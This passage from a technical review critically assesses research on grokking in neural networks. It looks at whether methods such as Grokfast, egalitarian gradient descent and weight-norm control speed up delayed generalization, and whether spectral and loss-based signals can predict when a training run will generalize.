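The 50-fold figure compares a run with both the filter and weight decay to a run with neither. In Lee and colleagues' results, the filter accounts for a factor of 13.6 and weight decay for a further factor of 3.7. But Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that raising weight decay without a filter also reduced the delay, up to a point beyond which the network no longer generalized fully. A fair test would therefore give the unfiltered run a well-chosen weight decay too.

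*A Simple Method for Accelerating Grokking*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a user called josh, raised this objection to the baseline behind the 50-fold claim. That baseline took about 40,000 steps to grok, while the post's own baseline, with weight decay, took about 2,000. The post also proposed a rival method with no frequency filter, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights once training accuracy reaches 99%. The accompanying code repository, *Delayed Compression* by vuciv, gives results with tuned settings for both methods and a limit of 2,000 steps. The penalty reached 95% accuracy sooner than Grokfast on addition (720 steps against 1,300) and subtraction (1,040 against 1,190), and tied with it on multiplication at 710. On division the penalty took 980 steps, while Grokfast did not reach 95% within the limit. The penalized networks were unstable after grokking, and a forum post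 covering one small family of tasks is limited evidence, but its point about the baseline is correct.

*NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) had already compared Grokfast with plain training more systematically, while testing its own method. With the same weight decay of 0.001 for Grokfast and plain training, the speed-up almost disappeared on addition and multiplication, but Grokfast-EMA was still about three times faster on subtraction.

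Other researchers have reproduced the large speed-up. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2026) reran the multiplication task with the original code and settings and found a 61-fold speed-up. Grokfast took 910 steps, exactly as reported, but the plain run took 55,780, about 40% more than in the original. But on a different task, combining permutations of five objects, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) found that Grokfast was slower than plain training on the same three random seeds, even at its best setting. That study tuned six published accelerators under one protocol.

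| Study | Task | Plain training (steps) | Grokfast (steps) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Multiplication | 39,890 | MA 790, EMA 910 | 50, 44 |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | Multiplication | 55,780 | EMA 910 | 61 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Multiplication | 1,280 | MA 1,150, EMA 1,400 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Addition | 1,650 | MA 1,780, EMA 1,820 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Subtraction | 4,330 | MA 2,990, EMA 1,340 | 1.4, 3.2 |
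| *Grokking as a Subspace Search* | Permutations | 59,250 | 77,500 | 0.8 |

On multiplication, Grokfast's time varies by less than a factor of two across these studies, while the time for plain runs varies by a factor of more than 40. The choice of baseline therefore explains most of the disagreement about the speed-up.

The filter still helped in some settings. At a weight decay of 0.01, plain training in Zhou and colleagues' setup failed to learn even the training examples, while Grokfast-MA grokked addition faster than it did at 0.001. Lee and colleagues also saw unstable training when they applied that weight decay without the filter. Grokfast may help partly by letting a network tolerate stronger weight decay on some tasks. On a harder task with five inputs, Grokfast-MA did not learn at 0.01 in the steps allowed. At 0.001 it succeeded in 8,853 steps, whereas neither plain training nor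 Grokfast-EMA succeeded within a million.

The filter's strength must also be chosen carefully. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) combined Grokfast with an extra training objective that shapes a network's internal representations. At λ = 2, all ten runs stalled. With a weaker filter, only five of ten grokked.

### Why slow gradients fail on their own

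When Lee and colleagues removed the fast gradients after a network had fitted its training data, the network failed to converge. It should have been able to train without them if they caused only overfitting. Using only slow gradients from the first step also made training much slower and less stable. Lee and colleagues concluded that faster grokking needs both fast and slow gradients, which contradicts a clean split into frequencies that cause overfitting and frequencies that cause generalization.

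It does not follow that the fast gradients contain information about the general solution. An average over 100 steps consists of gradients that are about 50 steps old on average, and late corrections cause oscillation. Consider again a single parameter in a parabolic valley, under plain gradient descent. If each step uses λ times the average of the last w gradients, and nothing else, the motion is stable only while

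learning rate × curvature < w·(1 − cos(π/w)) / λ

For w = 1 and λ = 1, this gives the usual limit of 2. For w = 100 and λ = 5, the limit is about 0.01, 200 times lower. In any steeper direction, the parameter crosses the minimum and keeps going because the average still consists mostly of gradients from the other side, so the swings grow. At the limit, the swings have a period of about 200 steps.

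Adding the raw gradient back restores stability in directions where the product of learning rate and curvature is between about 0.06 and 1.9, but not where it is between about 0.02 and 0.06. The raw gradient reverses as soon as the parameter crosses the minimum, which damps the oscillation. Adam would change these numbers, so the calculation cannot prove that delayed corrections caused the failure, but it does show that removing fast gradients can break training for a reason unrelated to memorization. The "slow-only" run would also produce its own slow oscillation, which someone monitoring the run could mistake for a sign of learning.

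### Adam and the equivalence theorem

Lee and colleagues prove that filtering the gradients has the same effect as applying the same filter to the updates. For a linear optimizer such as momentum, this is because the filter multiplies each frequency component by one constant and the optimizer multiplies it by another, so the order makes no difference.

However, their experiments used Adam and AdamW, which divide by recent gradient size, so the linearity no longer holds. Li and colleagues say that the squared gradients in this division make it hard to extend their own frequency analysis to Adam, and that it remains unclear how Adam treats the different frequencies.

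Suppose that the gradient in the drift-plus-flip example has a drift of 1 and a flip of size 3. Grokfast with α = 0.98 and λ = 2 raises the drift to 3 and the flip to 3.06. Adam then divides by the root mean square of the gradient, which has risen from 3.16 to 4.29. The drift in the updates grows from 0.32 to 0.70 times the learning rate, a factor of 2.2 instead of the theorem's 3. If the gradient were pure drift, Adam would cancel the amplification completely. The filter's effect on the updates therefore depends on how noisy the gradients are, which changes during training.

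The theorem also assumes a fixed sequence of gradients. In a real run, the filter changes the first update, so the network computes its next gradient at different parameter values. Even with a linear optimizer, the filtered run soon has different gradients from the unfiltered one.

### When fast components help

Li and colleagues examined whether the value of fast components changes during training. They trained image classifiers while varying how momentum filtered the gradients at each stage, and concluded that fast components help early and do harm late. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, training that favoured fast components first and slow ones later reached 77.0% test accuracy, while the opposite order reached 74.8%. With filters that amplified the favoured components instead of only weakening the others, the accuracies were 78.9% and 72.6%.

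Their optimizer, FSGDM, turns this into a schedule. At step t of a run of T steps, it sets the momentum coefficient to about

u(t) = t / (t + 0.033·T)

The momentum coefficient starts at zero, which leaves the gradient unchanged, and ends near 0.97, which multiplies drift by about 31 and halves the fastest component. On CIFAR-100, this schedule reached 81.4% accuracy, against 79.7% for constant momentum of 0.9. On the much larger ImageNet, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points (76.9% against 76.7%).

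Li and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the filter's shape from the effect of step size. Two of their baselines use a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and have identically shaped filters, but one multiplies every frequency by a factor ten times larger. That one scored 79.7% and the other 76.8%. Step size alone therefore made a bigger difference than FSGDM's whole advantage, and some of that advantage may come from larger steps late in training.

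Still, the finding agrees with Grokfast, which worked better when the filter started only after step 500. Both results suggest leaving early gradients unmodified, although Li and colleagues studied ordinary image classification, not grokking, and measured final accuracy instead of the time to a transition. If a frequency component's value depends on the stage of training, a monitor could not use the same threshold for slow power throughout a run.

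### Egalitarian gradient descent

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob attribute the delay in grokking to differences between directions in the gradient rather than between frequencies. A layer's gradient is a matrix, and its singular values give the strength of each direction. If the general solution depends on a weak direction, the network can fit its training data quickly but take much longer to generalize, because it learns slowly along that direction. In a simple classification problem with one strong feature and one weak feature of variance ε, they prove that the delay is of order 1/ε when the starting weights are large.

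Their remedy, egalitarian gradient descent (EGD), keeps the directions but sets all the singular values to 1:

G = U·S·Vᵀ becomes G̃ = U·Vᵀ

In the simple problem, this removes the dependence on ε. On addition modulo 97, a small network reached 95% accuracy after 116 passes through the training data instead of 5,392, which took 11 seconds instead of 157. On the transformer task where Grokfast took 910 steps, EGD took 1,170 and training was unstable. A version of EGD using approximate singular values took 980. On MNIST, EGD reached 85% accuracy in 700 steps and Grokfast in 1,800.

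Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob call EGD a simplified version of Grokfast. They argue that EGD weakens the strong directions of the gradient by dividing the component along each direction by that direction's singular value. They call the strong directions "high-frequency", but the term here refers to large singular values, not fast change over time. EGD uses only the current gradient, so it has no information about how quickly the components fluctuate.

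The two methods can have opposite effects. Suppose a layer's gradient has a steady component of size 3 in one direction and a component of size 1 in another that flips sign at every step. Grokfast, with the settings above, changes the sizes to 9 and 1.02, which increases the steady component's share of the gradient, while EGD changes both to 1, which reduces it. The methods agree only where the directions with the largest gradient components are also those where the gradient changes fastest. That is plausible in steep valleys, where parameters oscillate most, but it does not follow from the algebra for real networks.

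EGD speeds up grokking by equalizing gradient directions, and penalizing large weights speeds it up too. Neither method selects gradients by frequency, which weakens the case that slowness itself matters. Grokfast may work because the directions needed for generalization are weak and happen to change slowly.

### From intervention to prediction

Amplifying slow gradients can also speed up training without grokking. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, added a second, much slower average of past gradients to Adam. Their language model with 1.3 billion parameters performed about as well after 101 billion tokens, or pieces of text, as an AdamW model did after 197 billion. Unlike in Grokfast, the slow average does not affect the quantity Adam divides by. The result suggests that slow gradients help optimization in general, so a benefit from amplifying them is weak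 evidence that they are specially connected to generalization after memorization.

Grokfast also appears to change the path a network takes. The filter with w = 100 and λ = 5 multiplies drift by at most 6, so if it only sped up movement along the same path, we would expect a speed-up of about 6, not 13.6. Lee and colleagues compared the weights and found that the filtered networks ended about 16 times closer to their starting point than the unfiltered ones. Some of that gap may come from longer training, since they measured the final unfiltered networks at step 300,000 and weights can keep moving after accuracy has settled. But the networks already differed at step 500, when the filtered ones were about eight times farther from the start than the unfiltered ones. The slow component of a filtered run therefore differs from that of an ordinary run in more than speed.

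Even if Grokfast had isolated the cause of grokking, monitoring that cause might not help predict when grokking will happen. For example, raising the learning rate can make a network learn sooner, but if the learning rate is constant during a run, recording it doesn't help predict when the network will learn. Slow gradients could be similar. They might drive generalization with constant power throughout the delay before it, in which case amplifying them would shorten the delay, but monitoring their power would not show when it will end. Conversely, a signal can predict an event that it does not cause.

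To test whether low-frequency gradient power can warn of grokking, researchers would have to measure it in unmodified runs that grok at different times and in runs that never grok. Lee and colleagues plotted the frequency response of their filters, but not the spectrum of the gradients passing through them.

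## Retrospective studies of early loss oscillations and rival predictors

Unlike Grokfast, which alters the gradients, a monitor has to observe training without changing it. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a signal in the ordinary training loss. They wanted to map which training settings lead to grokking. This is slow when each run takes thousands of steps, so they tried to predict from the first 400 steps whether a run would generalize by step 10,000. Their study is retrospective, comparing early signals with outcomes they already had.

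### Hjorth parameters of the loss

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW, mainly on addition modulo 97. Each step used the whole training set, so minibatch noise cannot explain oscillations in the loss. When they trained on half of the pairs, one run fitted its training data within 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000, while another had not generalized by step 10,000. The learning curves oscillated in runs that grokked, and they conjectured that this oscillation would be measurable early in training.

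To measure it, they turned to three quantities that Hjorth introduced in 1970 for electrical recordings of the brain. All three come from moments of the power spectrum:

m(n) = ∫ ωⁿ·|F(ω)|² dω

Here F is the Fourier transform of the loss after subtracting its mean, and ω = 2πf. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues define

activity = m(0), mobility = √(m(2)/m(0)), complexity = √(m(4)/m(2))

Activity is the total power, which by Parseval's theorem is proportional to the variance of the loss over the recorded steps. Mobility is a typical frequency. Complexity is meant to measure how closely the signal resembles a sine wave, but for a pure sine wave this formula returns the frequency. The usual definition also divides by the mobility, so that every pure sine wave has a complexity of 1.

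Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by ω, so m(2) is the total power of the loss's rate of change and m(4) that of its acceleration. When steps are tiny, gradient descent follows dθ/dt = −G, where G is the gradient. The chain rule then gives

dL/dt = G·dθ/dt = −|G|²

d²L/dt² = −2G·dG/dt = 2GᵀHG = 2·Σ λᵢ(G·vᵢ)²

where H is the Hessian, and λᵢ and vᵢ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The loss therefore changes at a rate set by the size of the gradient, and this rate changes according to the curvature. This is attractive because curvature is expensive to compute directly.

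However, the first equation also implies that the loss never rises, so the derivation leaves out the oscillations that the measure is meant to detect. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues acknowledge that the equation fails for optimizers such as Adam and in very steep directions.

### Trend or oscillation?

The researchers say in an accompanying blog post, also called *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, that they used activity. They varied the learning rate and weight decay for several training shares, and plotted the activity of the first 400 steps beside the validation accuracy at step 10,000. The two maps looked similar, and the researchers took this as evidence that activity can stand in for later generalization, but they gave no threshold or error rate.

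Because activity is total power, a loss that falls smoothly can have high activity without oscillating. An untrained network that gives equal probability to 97 answers has a loss of ln 97 ≈ 4.6. The table shows the activity (as a variance) and mobility (in radians per step) of four invented loss curves over 400 steps.

| Loss curve | Activity | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 4.6 to 0.1 by step 300, then stays flat | 2.215 | 0.009 |
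| The same, plus a ripple of ±0.1 with a period of 20 steps | 2.220 | 0.017 |
| Falls steadily from 4.6 to 0.1 by step 100, then stays flat | 1.371 | 0.019 |
| No fall, with a ripple of ±0.5 and a period of 20 steps | 0.125 | 0.314 |

The ripple changes the activity by about 0.2%, while the timing of the fall changes it by more than a third. The ripple raises mobility, but a steeper smooth fall raises it just as much. Neither quantity can isolate oscillation without detrending.

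Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues do describe a filter for this purpose, but they call it a low-pass filter and say it removes constants, linear trends and smooth curves, which a low-pass filter would keep. They also describe their signature as the amplitude of the low-frequency components, which contain the trend. It is therefore unclear which kind of filter they used. If it was a high-pass filter that they misnamed, their activity measures oscillation, but if it was a low-pass filter, their activity mostly measures how the loss fell.

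Even with the trend removed, activity might only reflect the learning rate and weight decay. Generalization was most common when both were small. Large learning rates increased oscillation, often only later in training near a minimum, but did not directly produce grokking. An operator knows these settings before training starts, so activity is useful only if it predicts grokking better than they do. To test this, one could train with many random seeds at each setting and check whether activity separates the runs that grok from those that don't.

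The outcomes are uncertain too. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues count every run that generalizes as grokking, even without a delay. They also found that the step at which a run generalizes falls steeply as the training share r rises, roughly as a·r^(−7.73) + b for addition. With r in percent, their fitted values give about 1,500 steps at 50%, 5,600 at 30% and 97,000 at 20%. At a share of 20%, a run that had not generalized by step 10,000 could still have grokked much later.

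They suggest abandoning a run with untried settings 1,000 steps after the predicted time, though they caution that it might still have grokked. At 50%, this rule would have ended their own example run around step 2,500, long before it generalized at step 7,000. The method is meant to predict whether a run will grok, not when.

### The slingshot effect

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues draw on the slingshot effect, which Thilak and colleagues named in 2022, to explain the oscillations. With adaptive optimizers such as Adam, training can alternate between stable and unstable stretches, and in each cycle the weights grow quickly and then level off. According to Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues, Thilak and colleagues found that grokking occurred almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots and never without them.

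Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues saw similar bursts. Between bursts, the gradient was almost zero and the weights barely moved. During a burst, the loss jumped and fell back, the weights abruptly changed direction, and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian became negative. They suggest the network is crossing a valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which would produce oscillations similar to those at the edge of stability.

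The link to grokking is weaker. Capping the size of the gradient shrank the bursts and delayed generalization but did not prevent it. The cap also shortens the update steps, which alone could explain the delay. The bursts also continued after networks had generalized, so a burst is not necessarily a sign of an upcoming change.

A more basic objection is that slingshots cannot be necessary for grokking in general, because grokking also occurs without an adaptive optimizer that could become unstable. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Mallinar and colleagues in which a kernel method, with no neural network and no gradient descent, groks modular arithmetic.

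### Spectral entropy of representations

Truong and colleagues propose a predictor that doesn't use frequencies over training time. They feed the network 512 fixed training examples and record the vectors in its last layer before the output. The eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix show how much they vary in each of d independent directions. If p(k) is the share of the variance in direction k, the normalized spectral entropy is

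H = −Σ p(k)·ln p(k) / ln d

It equals 1 when the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one.

In ten runs of addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking, which came at step 14,360 on average. From these runs, Truong and colleagues fitted a power law:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000·(H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.70 the formula predicts grokking in about 4,700 steps. The fit explains 54% of the variance in remaining time, and the 95% interval for a single run is about ±6,000 steps, so grokking could come immediately or more than 10,000 steps later. Still, entropy seems to provide information that the number of steps already taken does not. In five further runs, which grokked between steps 9,200 and 26,500, a straight-line fit to the steps taken would explain only about 12% of the variance in the steps remaining.

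Two other figures look better than they are. The mean error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made one step before grokking, too late to be useful. The mean warning of 12,370 steps starts when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true grokking time, which an operator couldn't recognize until the run had grokked.

The value 0.609 is also a poor alarm threshold, because it is the average entropy H at the moment of grokking. In three of the five further runs, H was still above 0.609 when the network grokked. Truong and colleagues use a different rule, which raises an alarm when H drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, and get a mean lead of 1,020 steps. The alarm preceded grokking in all ten addition runs, but in only five of ten runs on permutations of five objects.

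To use the power law, an operator needs to know the entropy at grokking in advance. This value varies with the task (0.589 for multiplication and 0.655 for permutations), so the operator needs earlier runs of the same task that grokked. The architecture also matters. In a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without attention, trained on arithmetic modulo 41, the entropy H fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. An alarm based on entropy would have gone off during this run, apparently falsely.

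### Synchronization of the learned circuit

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measures whether a network's hidden units agree on a frequency. The method averages each unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer, and splits the result into waves across the answers. These frequencies are of the kind that Nanda and colleagues found in their addition network, not frequencies over training time. Each unit votes for its strongest wave. If the winning wave gets a share s of the votes and there are R candidates, the score is

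(s − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R)

which reaches 1 when all units agree. A network counts as synchronized once its score has stayed at 0.5 or above for 500 steps.

The first version of the paper presented synchronization as a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the circuit. Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim changed the weight decay but did not manipulate synchronization. The current version reports 180 new runs on nine tasks, of which 179 grokked.

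Synchronization usually came before grokking in these runs, but memorization of the training data came before grokking in all 179, and by a wider margin on average. Sivasankar points out that anything that changes while a network fits its training data will have a positive lead time.

| Task | Synchronized before grokking | Spread of the grokking step | Spread of the gap between synchronization and grokking |
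|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects | 20 of 20 | 1,142 | 1,518 |
| Multiplication modulo 59 | 19 of 20 | 613 | 1,356 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 17 of 19 | 549 | 1,110 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 13 of 20 | 289 | 1,124 |

The spreads are standard deviations across random seeds, in steps. If an operator forecast grokking by adding the average gap to the step at which a network synchronized, the forecast errors would vary as much as the gap does. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap varies more than the grokking step itself, so guessing the average grokking step would be more accurate. Across all tasks, the rank correlation between the synchronization step and the grokking step was only 0.18.

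The measure also requires knowledge of the task's algebra. For multiplication, the answers must be in discrete-logarithm order, which turns multiplication into addition. In that order, 17 of the 20 networks trained modulo 97 synchronized before grokking, but in ordinary numerical order, the same activations gave an early signal in only one network. Many tasks outside algebra may have no such order. The study also had only one run that failed to grok, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

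### Cascades in the gradient

Ping Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, starts from the gradients themselves and borrows a model of earthquakes. The method assigns the N entries of a gradient to the nodes of an artificial graph. Each entry whose magnitude is in the top tenth passes 30% of its value to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold in turn. The number of such events is the size of the cascade. Repeating this for models of different sizes gives an exponent D:

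largest cascade ∝ N^D

Random, independent gradients give D ≈ 1. For transformers learning addition modulo 59, Ping Wang found that D was about 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it. A companion paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports a change in the opposite direction, from 0.90 to 1.20, for small networks learning two-bit XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so the experiment could not test generalization to unseen data. To use D for monitoring, an operator would have to know in advance which direction of change to expect.

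D cannot be computed from a single training run because it is a slope across model sizes. Ping Wang used six sizes, from 6,635 to 115,003 parameters, and aligned the runs by their time relative to grokking, which can be determined only after grokking has occurred. D does not clearly cross 1 when plotted against ordinary training time.

More promisingly, D differed between groups of runs early in training. At epoch 100 it was about 1.02 for the group that grokked and 1.75 for the group that did not. Ping Wang puts the separation at 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. But the group that did not grok included every available model size, while the other included only six, so the mix of sizes may explain part of the difference. The runs were also grouped by outcome before they were compared, so the comparison doesn't show how an operator would classify a new run.

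### The weight norm

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is much simpler to compute. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch in how training and test loss change with this norm. When the weights are large, training loss is low but test loss is high, so a network can fit its training data quickly and then generalize only after weight decay has slowly shrunk the weights. Constraining the norm during training almost eliminated grokking.

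Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, looked for the norm at which grokking happens. In a multilayer perceptron learning addition modulo 59, it stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as they varied the training share from 30% to 65%. That looks like a threshold an alarm could use. But when they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value, the network grokked at every value they tried. The median time was 1,492 steps at a norm of 46.4, 4,077 at 54.6 and 13,426 at 62.8. Over this range the times follow a delay law:

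steps to grokking ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which an unconstrained run groks. Raising the norm by a tenth of that reference value roughly doubles the wait. At ρ = 1.3 the delay is shorter than the law predicts, but it is still about 28,000 steps.

The norm therefore affects how soon grokking occurs, but grokking does not require a particular norm, so a threshold taken from ordinary runs can fail when the training changes. Even for ordinary runs, an operator needs a reference norm from an earlier run that grokked under similar settings. This reference norm was about 49 with a weight decay of 3 and 63 with a weight decay of 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales activations, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as the share of data used for training changed,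 compared with 1 to 2% in the perceptron. Only the output layer's norm remained a consistent marker in the transformer.

The entropy and weight-norm studies share three authors but reach different conclusions about what controls the delay before grokking. In the entropy study's transformer, the norm explained only 7% of the variance in remaining time. Mixing the representations of different examples, which kept the entropy from collapsing, delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps even when the norm followed its usual course. The difference in architecture may account for the disagreement. The entropy study's perceptron never grokked with modulus 41, which the paper attributes to the lack of attention. But the weight-norm study's perceptron learned addition with the same modulus and grokked with all twelve random seeds at each norm tested, so the entropy study's training settings now seem a likelier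 cause.

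## Retrospective studies of the singular values of updates

Spectral Edge Dynamics, which Xu proposed in 2026, measures how strongly recent updates share a few common directions, based on the idea that this pattern changes when learning changes. Unlike the predictors in the previous section, it uses the relationship between successive updates. In a series of papers, Xu applies it to two language models and to grokking, and makes some of the most direct claims that updates can give early warning.

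### The spectral edge ratio

The rolling window holds W updates, δ₁ to δ_W, each a list of p numbers for a model with p parameters. Computing the singular values of the stacked updates directly is impractical when p is in the hundreds of millions, so Xu uses the dot product of every pair of updates instead:

G(i, j) = δᵢ·δⱼ

This W × W table is the Gram matrix, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_W. With W = 10, computing the matrix takes only 55 dot products, whatever the size of the model. The spectral edge ratio is the largest value of σₖ/σₖ₊₁.

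Suppose that every update is the sum of the same drift, with squared length a, and its own random part, with squared length b. In a space with millions of dimensions, the random parts are almost perpendicular to one another and to the drift. G then has a + b on its diagonal and a everywhere else. One eigenvalue is Wa + b and all the others are b, so

σ₁/σ₂ = √(1 + W·a/b)

If the drift accounts for 10% of the squared length, the ratio is 1.45 for W = 10 and 1.80 for W = 20. Quadrupling the batch size cuts b to a quarter and raises the ratio for W = 10 to 2.33, although the drift is the same in all three cases.

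The lengths of the updates also affect the ratios. Perpendicular updates have singular values equal to their lengths, so if the learning rate falls tenfold halfway through a window, the largest ratio is 10 even though no two updates share a direction.

### From dot products to frequencies

Singular values generally contain no information about frequency, but they do when training is in a steady state, where the dot product of two updates depends only on the time between them, so that G(i, j) = c(i − j). Multiplying G by a wave of frequency f and writing τ for i − j gives

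Σⱼ c(i − j)·e^(2πifj) = e^(2πifi) · Σ_τ c(τ)·e^(−2πifτ)

(In the exponents, the first i is the imaginary unit.) If updates more than a few steps apart are uncorrelated, the sum over τ is nearly the same for every row except those near the ends of the window. Multiplying the wave by G then approximately rescales it, so the wave is an approximate eigenvector of G. Its eigenvalue is the sum over τ, which is the power spectrum P(f) added up over all parameters.

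*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) uses the matrix version of this argument. A matrix with constant diagonals and nonzero entries only near the main diagonal behaves more like a circulant matrix as it grows. In a circulant matrix, each row is the previous row shifted one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, and the eigenvectors are always Fourier waves.

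The W eigenvalues thus approximate the power spectrum at frequencies spread evenly between zero and half a cycle per update. They are sorted by power rather than frequency, but the shape of each eigenvector shows which frequency its eigenvalue corresponds to. In a steady state, a large spectral edge ratio means only that a few frequencies have much more power than the rest. Any further information must come from changes within the window, but the approximation fails under those conditions. The approximation also holds in the limit of long windows, and ten updates is a short window.

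### Two language models

Xu first tested the 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using four random seeds and windows of ten 200-step updates. The ratio σ₂/σ₃ followed the same three phases in every run. It rose from about 1.2 between steps 1,000 and 5,000, stayed near a peak of 1.58 to 1.91 until about step 7,000, and then collapsed to below 1.20 at around step 7,500. Between 70% and 80% of the improvement in validation loss came during the rise. The loss levelled off 0 to 200 steps after the collapse, so the collapse came at most one checkpoint earlier.

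Even that small lead is doubtful. The first ten updates are not complete until step 2,000, but the reported rise starts near step 1,000. This suggests that the reported steps mark the start or middle of each window, whereas someone monitoring the run would have had to wait until the end of the window to see the rise.

The second test used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. At step 17,800, the training data changed from FineWeb to OpenWebText, another collection of web text. Xu tracked σ₃/σ₄ to estimate when the change occurred. The ratio's steepest slope and a t-test both gave step 18,000, and a running sum of deviations gave step 18,200. These estimates were only 200 to 400 steps late and used no information about the data. The ratio had a correlation of 0.87 with the validation loss.

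However, the learning-rate schedule changed at the same step as the data, from a cosine decay to a constant 3 × 10⁻⁵. A change in the length of the updates can shift the ratios by itself, and no run changed only one of the two. The loss also showed the change sooner, falling from 3.291 to 3.162 at the first checkpoint of the new phase, about three times as much as in the preceding 3,800 steps.

A monitor of this kind would also react twice to one event. Each time the window moves, one update enters and one leaves, so an abrupt change alters the singular values when the first new update enters and again when the last old one leaves. With W = 10 and checkpoints 200 steps apart, the second disturbance comes about 2,000 steps after the first and could be mistaken for a new event.

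### Does the ratio lead the loss?

To find out which series moves first, Xu subtracted a cubic trend from each, shifted one against the other, and looked for the shift that gave the strongest correlation, positive or negative.

| Model | W | Steps covered | Ratio | Size of correlation | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 10 | 2,000 | σ₂/σ₃ | 0.74 | Loss, by 200 steps |
| TinyStories | 15 | 3,000 | σ₂/σ₃ | 0.09 | Loss, by 400 steps |
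| TinyStories | 20 | 4,000 | σ₂/σ₃ | 0.55 | Ratio, by 200 steps |
| TinyStories | 25 | 5,000 | σ₂/σ₃ | 0.15 | Ratio, by 800 steps |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 2,000 | σ₃/σ₄ | 0.87 | Loss, by 200 steps |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 4,000 | σ₁/σ₂ | 0.80 | Neither |
| GPT-2 | 30 | 6,000 | σ₁/σ₂ | 0.88 | Ratio, by 400 steps |

The loss leads the ratio when windows are short, and the ratio leads only when they are longer. Xu attributes this reversal to the longer history that a large window covers, but averaging over a longer past normally delays a signal. For TinyStories, the way windows are dated could also explain the reversal. If each window is dated by its middle update, the ratio for W = 20 becomes available 2,000 steps after its nominal date, so an apparent lead of 200 steps is a delay of 1,800.

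The data are also limited. The TinyStories rows appear to come from a single seed, since the first row matches the figures for seed 42. The GPT-2 record contains 59 updates, so any two windows of 30 overlap. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 updates, so dozens of points on such a curve amount to very few independent observations.

Xu also ran Granger tests on GPT-2 to check whether past values of one series improve forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past values provide. At W = 10, the evidence was much stronger for the loss predicting the ratio (p = 1.7 × 10⁻¹²) than for the reverse (p = 0.046). At W = 20, only the ratio helped predict the loss (p = 0.002). At W = 30, both directions were significant, and the evidence was again stronger for the loss predicting the ratio (p = 0.003) than for the reverse (p = 0.032), so the stronger direction does not simply reverse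 as the window grows.

In a further test at W = 10, the loss explained 88% of the ratio's variance, and the remaining 12% still helped predict the loss (p = 0.018). This is the best evidence that the ratio adds information beyond the loss, but Xu advises caution about all these p-values because there are so few checkpoints.

Drift speed, the length of the average update in a window, is much simpler and does about as well on TinyStories. The updates in a window add up to the model's total displacement, so computing drift speed takes only the first and last checkpoints. It measures the power at zero frequency.

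| Seed | Correlation of σ₂/σ₃ with loss | Correlation of drift speed with loss |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 123 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 149 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Drift speed had the higher correlation on two of the four seeds and the higher average, 0.50 against 0.43. On GPT-2, σ₃/σ₄ had a correlation of 0.87 and drift speed 0.60, but Xu had picked σ₃/σ₄ because its correlation was the highest of the ratios tried. The ratio used on TinyStories, σ₂/σ₃, had the lowest, 0.21, so an operator who carried it over from the smaller model would have tracked the wrong quantity. Xu concedes that at GPT-2's scale the method has no practical advantage over measuring the validation loss.

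### A border inside the signal

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) revises the theory to treat all the singular values as signal. The largest ratio now separates dominant directions from weaker ones, rather than signal from noise.

The evidence for this is that even the smallest singular value was between 9 and 300 times the threshold ν·(p(W − 1))^¼. Here ν is the size of the noise in each parameter, and the threshold is the strength at which a pattern becomes detectable in such noise, according to random matrix theory. But the singular values of pure noise are all about ν√p, which is 65 times the threshold when p = 1.6 × 10⁸ and W = 10. Noise alone would therefore pass the test, so the comparison can't show that the weaker directions are signal.

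Xu also calculates the ratio expected if all directions were equally strong, and concludes that any ratio above 1.01 is highly significant. Perpendicular updates whose lengths differ by a little over 1% would exceed this very low threshold, and a learning-rate schedule can easily produce such differences.

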